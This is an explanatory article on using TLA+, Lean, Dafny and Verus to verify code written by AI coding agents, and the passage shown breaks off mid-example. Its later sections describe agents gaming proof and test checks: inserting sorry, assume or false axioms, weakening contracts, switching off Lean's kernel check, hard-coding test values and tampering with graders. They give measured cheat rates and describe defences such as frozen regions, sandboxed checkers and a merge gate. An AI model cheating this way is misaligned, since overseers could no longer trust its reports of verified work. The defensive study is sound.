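# Formal Specifications in TLA+, Lean and Similar Languages as Targets for AI Coding Agents

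## Specifications, models and machine-checked proofs

A formal specification is a precise statement, in a language with a mathematical meaning, of what a computer system may do or must achieve. The implementation is the program that runs. A formal specification leaves much less room for interpretation than ordinary prose, so a machine can compare it with a design or with code. Full proofs about code have mostly been confined to research projects, a few of which produced famous systems such as an operating-system kernel and a C compiler, as the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) observed in *Prediction*. Checking designs is more widespread. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle all use the specification language TLA+, according to its inventor, Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*.

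AI coding agents have brought these methods a much larger audience. A coding agent is a system built on a language model that edits files, runs tools and retries until a programming task is done. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who created the agent Claude Code, posted that the language model Claude Opus 5.5 had used the languages TLA+ and Lean to model parts of a software kit for building agents. The post drew about a million views, according to Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026) in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* Wayne (2026), a long-time teacher of TLA+, welcomed the attention in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, but called it "nonsense" that formal methods would solve the problem of agent-written software once and for all.

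TLA+ and Lean do different jobs. Lamport had a complete version of TLA+ by about 1995, and engineers use it mainly to describe how the parts of a system interact over time. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Contract verifiers such as Dafny and Verus check ordinary-looking code against stated conditions, mostly with automatic solvers. The example of a very small shop shows what each of them establishes.

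### One item, two clients

The shop has one item left and two clients, *a* and *b*. Each client's code first checks the stock and then, if the stock is above zero, takes the item. The shop must never sell an item it does not have, so the stock must never fall below zero.

A TLA+ model (unrelated to a language model) describes this as states and steps. A state gives every variable a value. This example needs only two variables, `stock` and `pc`. The variable `pc`, short for program counter, records what each client will do next.

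```
---- MODULE Shop ----
EXTENDS Integers
CONSTANT Clients
VARIABLES stock, pc
vars == <<stock, pc>>

Init == /\ stock = 1
        /\ pc = [c \in Clients |-> "check"]

Check(c) == /\ pc[c] = "check"
            /\ stock > 0
            /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![c] = "take"]
            /\ UNCHANGED stock

Take(c) == /\ pc[c] = "take"
           /\ stock' = stock - 1
           /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![c] = "done"]

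Next == \E c \in Clients : Check(c) \/ Take(c)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

NoOversell == stock >= 0
====
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `\E` means "there exists". A prime marks the value of a variable in the next state, so `stock' = stock - 1` relates two successive states and is true or false of them. `Check` and `Take` are formulas of this kind, which TLA+ users call actions, even though they look like commands. This is why the line `UNCHANGED stock` is necessary. Without it, the formula would allow the stock to change to any value when a client only looked at the shelf.

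`NoOversell` is the invariant, a condition that should hold in every state the system can reach. TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, tests it by starting from the initial state, applying `Next` in every possible way, and evaluating the invariant in each new state. The user must first fix the size of the system, here with `Clients = {a, b}`.

TLC needs deadlock checking switched off to reach the real bug in this model. TLA+'s *Model Overview Page* defines a deadlock as a state from which the next-state relation allows no further step, and treats normal termination as a harmless deadlock. If *a* buys the item before *b* has looked, *b* can never pass its check and the model stops. That is an acceptable outcome when the item is sold out, but with deadlock checking on, TLC would report it first and halt before finding the bug. The line `CHECK_DEADLOCK FALSE` in the configuration file switches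 the check off. According to TLA+'s documentation of the tool, the command-line flag `-deadlock` also switches it off, though most people would guess the opposite.

With the check off, the model has nine reachable states, and the last one TLC reaches breaks the invariant after four steps:

| Step | stock | client *a* will | client *b* will |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | check | check |
| *a* checks | 1 | take | check |
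| *b* checks | 1 | take | take |
| *a* takes | 0 | (done) | take |
| *b* takes | −1 | (done) | (done) |

Both clients read correct information, but *b*'s is out of date by the time *b* acts. This is a race condition, a bug that depends on the order in which overlapping activities run. In a very similar textbook example from Lamport, each of *N* processes reads a number and then, in a separate step, writes back that number plus one. The final result can be anything from 1 to *N*.

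The repair is to merge the check and the take into a single step.

```
Reserve(c) == /\ pc[c] = "check"
              /\ stock > 0
              /\ stock' = stock - 1
              /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![c] = "done"]

Next == \E c \in Clients : Reserve(c)
```

Only three states remain: nobody has bought, *a* has bought, or *b* has bought. The stock is 1 or 0 and the invariant holds. This version changes the grain of atomicity, meaning how much happens in one indivisible step. Writing `Reserve` as one step in the model does not make it indivisible in the real shop. The programmer or agent still has to do that with a lock, a database transaction or a single conditional update. Otherwise, the shop can still oversell even though the model is correct.

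The models Lamport knows of from engineers are longer than this, at roughly 200 to 2,000 lines, and usually describe only the critical parts of a system where activities overlap. The makers of Virtuoso, a real-time operating system that controlled instruments on the Rosetta comet probe, wrote the entire design of its successor in TLA+. The successor's code was about ten times smaller than Virtuoso's, a result Lamport calls unusual.

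### What the formula allows and what it requires

The line beginning `Spec` has the form that nearly all TLA+ specifications share. In mathematical notation, with the optional last part included, it is

Init ∧ □[Next]<sub>vars</sub> ∧ fairness.

A behaviour is an infinite sequence of states, and the formula is true of exactly the behaviours that the specification permits. `Init` constrains the first state. The box □ means "always", so [Next]<sub>vars</sub> must hold for every step. It abbreviates "either a `Next` step occurs, or no variable in `vars` changes". A step that leaves all these variables unchanged is called a stuttering step.

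TLA+ permits stuttering for three reasons. First, a behaviour describes a whole universe that contains the shop, and other things in that universe, such as a payment service, must be able to change while the shop does not. Second, a behaviour is an infinite sequence, so a finished shop continues by stuttering forever. The third reason, explained below, concerns comparing a coarse description with a finer one.

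Without its last part, the formula also permits a shop that stutters from the beginning and never sells anything. Such a shop satisfies `NoOversell`. Mészáros and colleagues built this problem into a teaching game about electing a leader among three computers. A typo stops anything from happening, but the check that there are never two leaders still passes.

This is the reason for distinguishing safety from liveness. A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives exact definitions. A behaviour satisfies a safety property if and only if every finite opening stretch of it does, so a violation always occurs at an identifiable point, such as the fifth row of the table above. With a liveness property, any finite stretch can continue into a behaviour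 that satisfies it. No finite record can refute "the item eventually sells", because the sale could still happen later. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed that every property is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

In TLA+, the claim that somebody eventually gets the item is `<>(\E c \in Clients : pc[c] = "done")`, where `<>` means "eventually". The model so far does not satisfy this claim because it allows the shop to stutter forever. Fairness assumptions exclude such behaviours. Weak fairness of an action, written WF, means that the action must eventually occur if it stays possible from some point on. With WF<sub>vars</sub>(Next) added, the repaired shop eventually sells its item.

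Strong fairness (SF) covers an action that is possible again and again but not continuously. Suppose the shop restocks one item each morning and another client always buys it first. Client *b* has infinitely many chances to buy, but each is brief, so weak fairness allows *b* to go without forever. Strong fairness of *b*'s purchase requires that *b* eventually buys an item.

An assumption of this kind must not restrict which steps are permitted. "Both clients eventually have the item" is a liveness property by Lamport's definition, but if it is added to the repaired one-item model, no behaviour satisfies the whole formula, so every claim about "all permitted behaviours" becomes trivially true. Lamport's machine closure requirement excludes this by requiring that every finite sequence allowed by the first two parts can be extended to a behaviour that satisfies all three. WF and SF meet this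 requirement when they are applied to actions that are part of `Next`.

All of these properties apply to one behaviour at a time, which Wayne considers the most interesting limit. "The stock never goes negative" is a property of this kind, but "it is possible for *b* to get the item" is not, because it claims that some behaviour exists. A statement about the 95th-percentile response time is also excluded, because it concerns many behaviours together.

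### A proof about one function

Here is the same rule as a function in Lean, with a theorem about it.

```lean
def reserve (stock : Int) : Int :=
  if stock > 0 then stock - 1 else stock

theorem reserve_nonneg (stock : Int) (h : 0 ≤ stock) :
    0 ≤ reserve stock := by
  unfold reserve
  split <;> omega
```

The theorem is that, for every integer `stock`, if the stock starts out non-negative (the assumption `h`), the result is non-negative too. The assumption is necessary because `reserve` returns −3 unchanged. The text after `by` is the proof. `unfold` replaces the name by its definition, and `split` makes one case for each branch of the `if`. In the first case, the stock is above zero. Since it is an integer, it is at least 1, and subtracting 1 leaves at least 0. A stock of 0.5 would instead become negative. In the second case, the result is the old stock, which is non-negative by `h`.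 The command `omega` does this arithmetic automatically. It is a decision procedure for linear arithmetic over natural numbers and integers, as the teaching site Third Bit explains.

Commands like `omega` are tactics, small programs that search for a proof. They can be elaborate and have bugs. According to Lean's reference manual, each tactic has to produce a complete proof term in Lean's core language, and the kernel only checks such terms. If a bug makes a tactic produce an invalid term, the kernel rejects it. The same check applies to a proof from a language model, which is a large part of Lean's appeal for work with agents. Someone still needs to read the theorem, but no one needs to trust or even understand how the proof was found.

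This theorem covers a single call to `reserve`. If both clients call it at once, each reads a stock of 1 and gets back 0, and the theorem holds for both calls. If each client then writes its result back, the stock ends at 0 and two customers have bought one item. The Lean proof has no gap, but the theorem relates one input number to one output number and doesn't cover two callers sharing a stock. Lean can also express the interleaved version, but someone would have to define the states and steps, much as in the TLA+ model, and prove a different theorem.

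In this last scenario the stock never goes negative, so `NoOversell` would also have held. The write-back version needs a further property stating that the shop never sells more items than it had. Noticing that a property is missing is a separate problem from checking the listed ones.

### The same function under a contract

A contract lists the conditions that a function may assume on entry and must guarantee on exit. In Dafny it sits directly above the code:

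```dafny
method Reserve(stock: int) returns (left: int)
  requires stock >= 0
  ensures left >= 0
  ensures stock > 0 ==> left == stock - 1
{
  if stock > 0 { left := stock - 1; } else { left := stock; }
}
```

The second `ensures` line rules out a method that always returns 0, which the first alone would accept. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, gives the standard example of the same mistake. If a contract for sorting doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, it accepts any sorted list as output.

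This listing contains no proof. Dafny turns the code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a set of conditions true together. The solver checks whether any input meets the entry conditions but breaks an exit condition. To break `left >= 0` on the first branch, an integer would have to satisfy stock ≥ 0, stock > 0 and stock − 1 < 0. On the second branch, it would have to satisfy stock ≥ 0, stock ≤ 0 and stock < 0. No such integer exists in either case, so the guarantee holds for all integers, and the solver shows this without trying them one by one. If the `if` were deleted so that the method always subtracted, stock = 0 would meet the entry conditions and break the exit condition, and Dafny would reject the method.

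Verus does the same kind of work for programs in the language Rust. Automation is limited in both tools. A loop can run any number of times, so the author has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that every pass through the loop preserves. Harder algorithms also need helper lemmas and arguments that the program terminates. Statements about "all *x*" need hints, called triggers, that guide how the solver chooses values for *x*. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) report in *TLA-Verus* that wrong triggers can make the solver loop forever or run out of memory. They also complain that a failed Verus run identifies the assertion that failed but gives no counterexample like TLC's five-row table.

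The Dafny contract has the same blind spot as the Lean theorem. It describes one call.

### What a test, a bounded check and a proof establish

A test of the original two-step shop runs the code once and looks at the result. The obvious test lets *a* buy, then lets *b* try, and passes. Four of the six ways to interleave the clients' four operations oversell, but on a real machine those four are much less likely than the other two, since the gap between check and take may last only microseconds. Lamport points out that a concurrent program can run correctly for years and then start failing often because somebody changed the hardware, the operating system or even the other programs on the machine. A passed test shows that one execution of the real code, in one order, came out right.

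A bounded model check covers every possible order of steps within its bounds. TLC's check of the repaired shop proves that no interleaving of two clients over one item breaks the invariant. Strictly, it establishes nothing about three clients or a stock of five. Checking ever larger cases soon becomes impractical. In the leader-election game of Mészáros and colleagues, the number of states grows from 38 with three computers to more than a million with nine. Small instances expose many bugs in practice, but whether they are enough for a given design is, in Lamport's words, a matter of "engineering judgment".

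A proof removes the bound. For the repaired shop it has two parts. The invariant holds at the start, and if it holds before a step then it holds after the step:

Init ⇒ Inv, and Inv ∧ [Next]<sub>vars</sub> ⇒ Inv′.

By induction, the invariant then holds in every reachable state, for any number of clients and any non-negative initial stock. The second part for `Reserve` is the same arithmetic that `omega` did in Lean: the step requires stock > 0, so stock − 1 ≥ 0. Because the reservation is indivisible, the Lean theorem about one call is enough for the induction even when clients run concurrently. In the two-step model, the same argument fails at `Take` because a state with a stock of 0 and a client about to take satisfies the invariant, but the next state violates it.

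The proof is rarely this easy. A condition can hold in every reachable state and still fail the second part, because the induction covers every state that satisfies the condition, including states that never arise. The author must then find a stronger condition that every step preserves. For Lamport's little counting program, the extra clauses track how many processes have finished, and Lamport warns that finding them is hard without practice. An SMT solver or a tactic can often check such a condition within seconds, but finding it has traditionally been the part that requires skill.

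### Refinement, trusted base and the price of seL4

Applying a proof about a model to the program requires showing that the program refines the model, meaning that every behaviour of the implementation corresponds to one that the specification allows. The two can be compared because the specification allows stuttering steps, which leave its state unchanged. In Lamport's example, a clock that shows hours, minutes and seconds implements a clock that shows only hours and minutes. Fifty-nine of every sixty steps of the first clock are stuttering steps of the second.

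Refinement fails in the shop example when the repaired one-step model is the specification and the two-step model is the candidate implementation. Suppose a client that has checked but not yet taken corresponds to one that has not yet acted in the specification. A check then leaves the specification's state unchanged, so it is a stuttering step. The first take matches `Reserve`, but the second moves the stock from 0 to −1, which no step of the specification does. If `Check` also requires that no other client is between checking and taking, as a lock would ensure, the second take can no longer occur, and the two-step model refines the one-step model.

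For most software, nobody proves refinement down to the code. Trace validation, which compares recorded runs of the real system with the steps its model allows, takes less work but gives weaker evidence that the code matches the model. The best-known full proof is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system and has unlimited access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) connected three descriptions of the kernel in the proof assistant Isabelle: an abstract specification of what each system call does, a detailed executable version, and the C code. They proved that the C code refines the executable version and that the executable version refines the abstract specification, so the C code refines the abstract specification too. They did this by showing that whenever the more detailed description takes a step, the more abstract one has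 a matching step that leaves the two in corresponding states again. Given their assumptions, the kernel cannot crash, no system call loops forever, and no malicious argument to a system call can subvert the kernel.

Those assumptions make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to be true of the running program. For seL4 in 2009, it included the C compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, cache management, and the processor. Any trusted base also includes the specification. Klein and colleagues concede that an implementation proof shows only that the code has "precisely the same bugs" as the specification, but they argue that the specification is much simpler to reason about and that whole classes of bugs are gone.

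The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Kleppmann calculates that this comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of proof work for every line of C.

About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools, libraries and other groundwork, and the team expected to verify a similar kernel in six person-years. But the design also made the proof easier by avoiding concurrency, which causes the failure in the shop example. seL4 ran on a single processor with interrupts mostly switched off, because proofs about concurrent programs are much harder than proofs about sequential ones. Most of the labour went into more than 150 invariants, many of which depended on one another.

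Kleppmann argues that at that price, the expected cost of the bugs in most systems was lower than the cost of proving them absent, so industry mostly did without proofs. In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that language models would reverse that comparison. Proof scripts are an unusually good task for a model that sometimes makes things up, because the checker rejects every invalid attempt and the agent can try again. The difficulty then moves to writing the specification and knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people care about.

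## How a coding agent is held to a specification

The retry loop in Kleppmann's prediction needs a proof checker, an agent that keeps trying, and someone to keep the specification fixed, decide which text the agent may change, and run a final check that the agent cannot influence. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete version of this loop. It uses VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 competitive-programming problems that each come with a Rust solution and a Verus contract. Claude Opus 5.5 proved in Lean that every solution meets its contract.

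### The loop, step by step

Rust-Prover, a pipeline by Serbanuta and colleagues, restates each Verus contract, translates the contract and code into Lean, and generates a theorem from the two. The agent that writes the proof therefore does not write the specification. For a function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer, the theorem is that every input gives the reversed number, or 0 if that number does not fit in 32 bits.

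An automatic translator handled 768 of the contracts, and agents restated the other 239. If a contract lost part of its meaning in the process, a valid proof would prove the wrong theorem. The team therefore ran the contracts against the benchmark's test suites, which contain both correct cases and deliberately corrupted ones. These tests settled 658 contracts. Reviews of the rest, some one by one and some by sample, found none wrong or weakened.

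The agent then receives the Rust code, the problem description and a Lean file that ends in the theorem, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. It may fill in the proof but change nothing else.

What comes back when the agent runs the checker depends on the tool. Lean returns an unproved goal. Suppose somebody had left the assumption `h` out of the shop theorem. After `split`, Lean would show this for the branch in which nobody can buy:

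```
stock : Int
h✝ : ¬stock > 0
⊢ 0 ≤ stock
```

The first two lines list what the proof may use (the dagger marks a name that Lean generated), and ⊢ introduces what remains to be proved. The goal is false for a stock of −3, so no proof exists. An agent that reads the goal can see which assumption is missing, but it must not add that assumption, because doing so would change the theorem. In Rust-Prover, an agent that believes a theorem is false returns it and explains why.

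Verus reports only the failed assertion, without a counterexample like TLC's, so the agent cannot easily tell whether the code is wrong, the contract is wrong or the solver needs a hint. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that a bare pass or fail from a solver gives a language model nothing to learn from, and considers Lean's step-by-step goals a major advantage. Strong models seem to manage despite Verus's limited feedback. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest reference proofs, under the benchmark's Verus rules, it solved all but one.

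For each theorem, the agent had three hours and 40 official checks, plus unlimited runs on scratch copies. Of the 1,325 theorems, 944 passed the first official check, and none took more than seven. Retrying does not make up for a weak model, though. When Strelbytska and colleagues allowed ten attempts at each Verus proof, the weakest of their eleven models used all ten on nearly every task and still proved almost nothing.

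Rust-Prover checks each proof instead of relying on the agent's report that it has finished. It requires the theorem and the surrounding generated Lean code to match the originals byte for byte, has Lean list the axioms the proof depends on, and rebuilds everything in a clean copy of the repository. If the rebuild fails, the theorem counts as unproved.

### Three ways to arrange the work

VeriContest starts with existing code. The agent supplies only the proof and cannot change the program, so if the program has a bug, the agent should produce no proof.

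When the formal specification comes first, the agent writes both the program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) calls this vericoding. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) sets up 43 Lean repositories with fixed data types, function signatures and a total of 2,705 specifications, and leaves the function bodies and proofs to the agent. In its example of a small bank, one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. The agent may choose any implementation that meets all the specifications, and some agents wrote simpler algorithms than the reference ones because the simpler ones were easier to prove correct. This is legitimate, but it leaves qualities outside the specifications, such as speed, unprotected.

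Vero also lets the agent formally challenge a specification. Each specification is a statement about an arbitrary implementation, so the agent can try to prove that no implementation could satisfy it. The kernel checks that proof like any other. While Ye and colleagues were building the benchmark, such proofs exposed several errors that their manual review had missed.

The loosest way to hold an agent to a specification is to keep a design model alongside ordinary code. The agent writes a TLA+ model, runs TLC and repairs the design until the invariants hold. It then writes the program in the project's usual language, but TLC does not check that program. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to the systems that test and score coding agents. TLC checks six rules in its small TLA+ model, but the model omits file permissions, processes and logs. *BenchShield* therefore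 adds probes that record events in each real run as evidence that the run followed the model.

### Why the author does not have to be trustworthy

When the checker examines the code itself, the case for the method rests on an idea from the 1990s. George Necula and Peter Lee, at Carnegie Mellon University, developed proof-carrying code for computers that must run a program from a stranger. One of their cases was the packet filter, a small program that an operating-system kernel runs on each piece of incoming network traffic. It works like this:

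1. The kernel's owner publishes a safety policy, for instance that a filter may read only the packet and write only to its own scratch memory.
2. The stranger sends the filter together with a proof.
3. The kernel computes a logical formula from the filter's code. If the formula is true, the filter obeys the policy.
4. The kernel checks that the proof proves exactly this formula, and from then on runs the filter at full speed without supervising it.

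It does not matter who wrote the filter or how. Altering the code in transit also alters the formula, so the old proof still passes only if the altered filter is safe too. The harder job falls to the code's producer, as it should, because finding a proof can take great ingenuity, while the recipient's check is mechanical. Necula's policies were modest and mostly concerned memory. Agents now prove that a program computes the right answer, but the reasoning about trust is the same.

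In December 2025, Kleppmann argued that language models should prove the code they write correct, partly because proofs are getting easier to produce and partly because people otherwise have to review the code. He imagines engineers ignoring generated code as they now ignore a compiler's machine code. The comparison is a little generous, because a compiler starts from a complete program that determines everything the machine code should do, while a specification usually determines less. Nobody would prove or review whatever the specification leaves out.

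De Moura, who has a stake in Lean, treats only its kernel, a few thousand lines of code, as trusted. He also argues that a company that sells both the AI and the verifier has a conflict of interest, so the verifier should be open source and no single vendor should control it.

De Moura mainly contrasts proof with testing. An agent can fit its code to any fixed set of tests. De Moura's example is a C compiler, written by Anthropic's agents, that contains hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs.

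Kim Morrison, of the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library, in Lean with little guidance. The new version passed the library's existing tests, and Claude proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original at every compression level, for inputs under one gibibyte. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the evidence that the new version behaves like zlib still comes from the tests.

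In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues extended the idea from programs to whole AI systems. Their "guaranteed safe AI" proposal calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on it, and a verifier that certifies the AI against both. The newsletter Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods? was named after the proposal until late 2025. Its author dropped the old name because they found the proposal "very scifi" and saw more value in nearer-term, less controversial security work.

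### What the agent does besides writing code

In Necula's proof-carrying code, the untrusted producer works elsewhere and sends the host only the code and its proof. A coding agent works on the developer's own machine, with a command line, often a network connection and sometimes passwords. Proving its code correct does not limit what the agent does there. For example, an agent could leak the customer database while writing a sorting function that is proved correct.

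In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) proposes requiring a proof that each action is safe before an agent may carry it out. The proposal responds to incidents in which agents leaked data, made purchases without permission or followed instructions planted in the material they read. It depends on a specification of safe actions, which is surely harder to write than one for sorting.

According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, tactics can do anything on the machine when they run, so compiling a hostile proof can compromise the computer meant to check it.

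Despite this objection, the logic of proof-carrying code still holds, but only if the author can influence the checker solely through the submitted text. This condition was easy to meet in the 1990s, and much of the engineering around coding agents is meant to restore it.

### How a check can pass and establish nothing

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are built to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This seems to conflict with de Moura's remark about gaming, but both can be right, because nobody can game a real proof of the right theorem, while an agent under pressure to get a passing result may produce something that only looks like one.

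The simplest way to avoid a proof is to use an escape hatch, a language feature that lets an author declare a fact without proving it. In Lean the most familiar is `sorry`, a placeholder people use while outlining a proof. It relies on an axiom that, as Lean's documentation warns, can prove anything. Authors can also declare their own axioms, and The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* cautions that a false one undermines every proof built on it. In Verus, `assume` adds a fact without proof, and the marker `external_body` makes Verus accept a function's stated guarantees without checking its body.

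Real projects need these features because a program relies on hardware, an operating system and other people's libraries, and its author has to state assumptions about them somewhere. Inside a proof, however, an assumption takes the place of the reasoning that the proof should supply. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a typical case in which a language model ends a function by assuming the condition it had to prove, and Verus accepts the result.

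A proof can also be vacuous without using any escape hatch. Assumptions that cannot all hold make any conclusion trivially true, as with the impossible liveness condition in the one-item shop. If the shop theorem assumes both `stock < 0` and `0 ≤ stock`, Lean will accept a proof that the result is 17.

Strelbytska and colleagues encountered a subtler case in a public TLA+ specification of a protocol by which computers elect a leader. An agent was asked to prove that no two computers ever lead in the same term, but it declared the property false and offered a ten-step counterexample. A second agent checked the counterexample and found that its first step was impossible under the specification, which required one variable to take two different values at once. The first agent then proved the property in one more round. The property holds because no computer in a group of two or more ever gets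 as far as standing for election, so the proof, though sound and obtained without cheating, establishes nothing about elections.

An agent can also pass verification by changing the specification. In the Dafny contract for the shop, it could delete the second `ensures` line and return 0 every time, or add a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs. Dafny checks the code only against the new contract, so verification succeeds. An agent that honestly believes an assumption is missing would make the same edit as one that is cheating, so a screening script has to compare the specification's text with the original, whatever the agent's motive.

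The agent can also disable the check itself. Zheng and colleagues found an example in Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark for agents that work at a command line. In a Lean task, the agent's submission included a setting that switched off the kernel's check. The grader ran in isolation and rebuilt the project from scratch, but it kept the agent's setting and so gave full marks to a submission that was not a proof.

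### Acceptance checks

The simplest defence against cheating is to tell the agent the rules. The prompt in *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of proof tasks from Rust systems, forbids the agent to change contracts or executable code or to use `assume`. It also tells the agent to run a cheat checker on its work before finishing. This catches accidental violations, but a check that only the agent runs doesn't protect against an agent that ignores it.

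Freezing the parts of a file that the agent must not change works better. Strelbytska and colleagues divide each evaluation file into a fixed library of definitions, the fixed problem and an empty proof. They take only the proof from the model's output and reattach it to the original definitions and problem. Ye and colleagues copy only the permitted regions into a fresh copy of the repository, which discards edits made anywhere else. For agents that return a whole file, a tool can compare the structure of the old and new versions and reject the new one if its contracts or executable code differ. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) used such a comparison on a Lean prover that had learned to cheat, and classified its methods of cheating into nine patterns.

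A theorem's meaning can change even when its wording is frozen, because the wording depends on definitions elsewhere. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), which covers Rocq and Lean, therefore also bans new imports, which can hide redefinitions. Ye and colleagues use a language model as an additional judge to look for declarations that make what the program executes differ from what Lean reasons about.

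For the proof itself, The Lean Language Reference recommends a ladder of checks, each of which includes the protection of the one before.

| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Lean builds the file without errors or warnings | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | `sorry` in a lemma that the theorem uses; false axioms |
| List the axioms | Exposes `sorry` anywhere in the chain, and any added axiom | Code that adds theorems behind the kernel's back |
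| `lean4checker` replays the stored proofs through the kernel | Catches theorems that skipped the kernel | Hostile code that changes how Lean reads the theorem or takes over the machine |
| `comparator` builds the proof in a sandbox and checks it outside | Compares the proved theorem with a trusted copy | A misleading theorem, a faulty kernel, a leaky sandbox |

The list of axioms should contain at most Lean's three standard ones. An entry for "native evaluation" means that the proof also depends on Lean's compiler being correct, and neither of the last two tools can check such a proof.

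The lower rungs guard against failures that have already occurred. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traced at least three proofs claimed for the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug, since fixed, that let an unfinished Lean proof through without the usual warning. It recommends that every evaluation inspect the axioms.

`comparator` comes closest to restoring Necula's conditions. The post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* explains that only an inert file of definitions and proofs leaves the sandbox, so none of the agent's code runs alongside the proof checker. Its two authors have nevertheless bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass `comparator` and take at least 48 hours to expose despite attention from experienced Lean users. Both expect agents to try to get such a proof accepted, but they disagree about whether it would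 fool the experts for that long.

Rechecking proofs with independent kernels reduces the remaining risk from a kernel bug. Lean (2026) lists separate kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and any disagreement between them indicates a bug. In October 2026, de Moura told Lorica that two of the alternative checkers are themselves verified (Lorica 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*).

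### The TLA-Verus merge gate

These checks work only if the agent cannot skip them. An autonomous agent often has administrator rights on its machine, which could let it put its own unchecked proof into the repository's main branch. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska et al.) therefore splits the work among three Unix accounts, none of which has administrator rights.

The prover is a language model that writes proofs in its own copy of the repository. The reviewer is a second language-model session that starts without the prover's history, reads each addition and returns a verdict with a list of faults. The gatekeeper is a set of ordinary scripts whose account owns the official repository and is the only one that can merge. The prover can run only eight fixed commands with the gatekeeper's authority, including ones that request a mechanical check, a review or a merge. The gatekeeper merges a version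 only if the mechanical checks and the reviewer have both accepted it and neither has ever rejected it.

Every verdict goes into a ledger that the prover can read but not write. The gatekeeper signs each record with a key that the prover cannot read, and each record contains a hash of the one before, so a deleted record can be detected. *Truthgate* (2026) applies a related idea to ordinary coding tasks. It reaches each verdict by applying fixed rules to signed evidence, so anyone can re-run the rules and confirm that they give the same verdict.

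The reviewer is in principle the weakest part, since one language model may well miss the same errors as another. But its approval cannot replace the mechanical checks. The reviewer could accept a clumsy proof or a false claim that a property is unprovable, but the checks would still reject an added `assume`. In the election protocol, without the reviewer, the log would have recorded a true property as false, and someone would have looked for the wrong bug.

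### How often agents do this

Few teams have measured such behaviour on formal proofs. Strelbytska and colleagues classified the failed attempts on tasks that a model never solved. They included an older set of 150 short Verus functions, for which models return the whole file. In 5% of the failures on this set, Verus accepted the proof but the cheat check rejected it because the model had edited the code or the contract. The figure was 0 to 1% on the team's own tasks, for which models return only the proof. The two sets also differ in other ways, but preventing models from editing the code and contract probably accounts for much of the drop.

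These are shares of failures, not of all attempts, and they vary widely between models. On the older set the figure was 27% for GPT-5.6-terra and 24% for Grok 4.5, against 2% for the much weaker gpt-oss-120b. That model's figure is low because it mostly failed on syntax, so it seldom produced anything that Verus would accept.

There is more evidence about cheating on ordinary tests, and the rates are higher. *Truthgate* gave Claude models coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so every pass is a cheat. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that one of the team's models tampered with the test machinery in about 8% of training runs. After the team began monitoring the agent's behaviour and filtered out badly specified tasks, the rate of hacked solutions on three coding benchmarks fell from 28.57%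 to 0.56%.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can cheat when asked to, and found exploits in 22% of 1,860 test-based tasks. On a smaller set, moving the grader to a separate workspace cut Claude Opus 5's success with published tricks from 95% of attempts to 18%. When the model could read the grader's source code, the same separation cut its success only from 99% to 96%, and repeated rounds of attack and repair brought it down only to 63%. Lean and its checkers are open source, so an agent that writes proofs can always read the source. But it has far less to attack than in a typical test suite, provided that the grader receives only the proof from the agent's workspace.

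## Writing code and its proof against a given contract

Even when the contract is fixed and nobody can tamper with the checker, an agent must write both a program and enough reasoning for the checker to accept that the program meets the contract. *A benchmark for vericoding* found that language models write the programs easily and struggle mainly with the proofs.

### A loop and its invariant

The shop's `Reserve` method needed no supporting reasoning because it has no loop. The method below fills a batch of orders one at a time. Its contract requires that the shop never sell more items than it had, a property that `NoOversell` left out.

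```dafny
method SellBatch(stock: int, orders: int) returns (left: int, sold: int)
  requires stock >= 0 && orders >= 0
  ensures left >= 0 && left + sold == stock
  ensures sold <= orders
  ensures left == 0 || sold == orders
{
  left, sold := stock, 0;
  while left > 0 && sold < orders
    invariant left >= 0 && sold <= orders
    invariant left + sold == stock
    decreases left
  {
    left, sold := left - 1, sold + 1;
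  }
}
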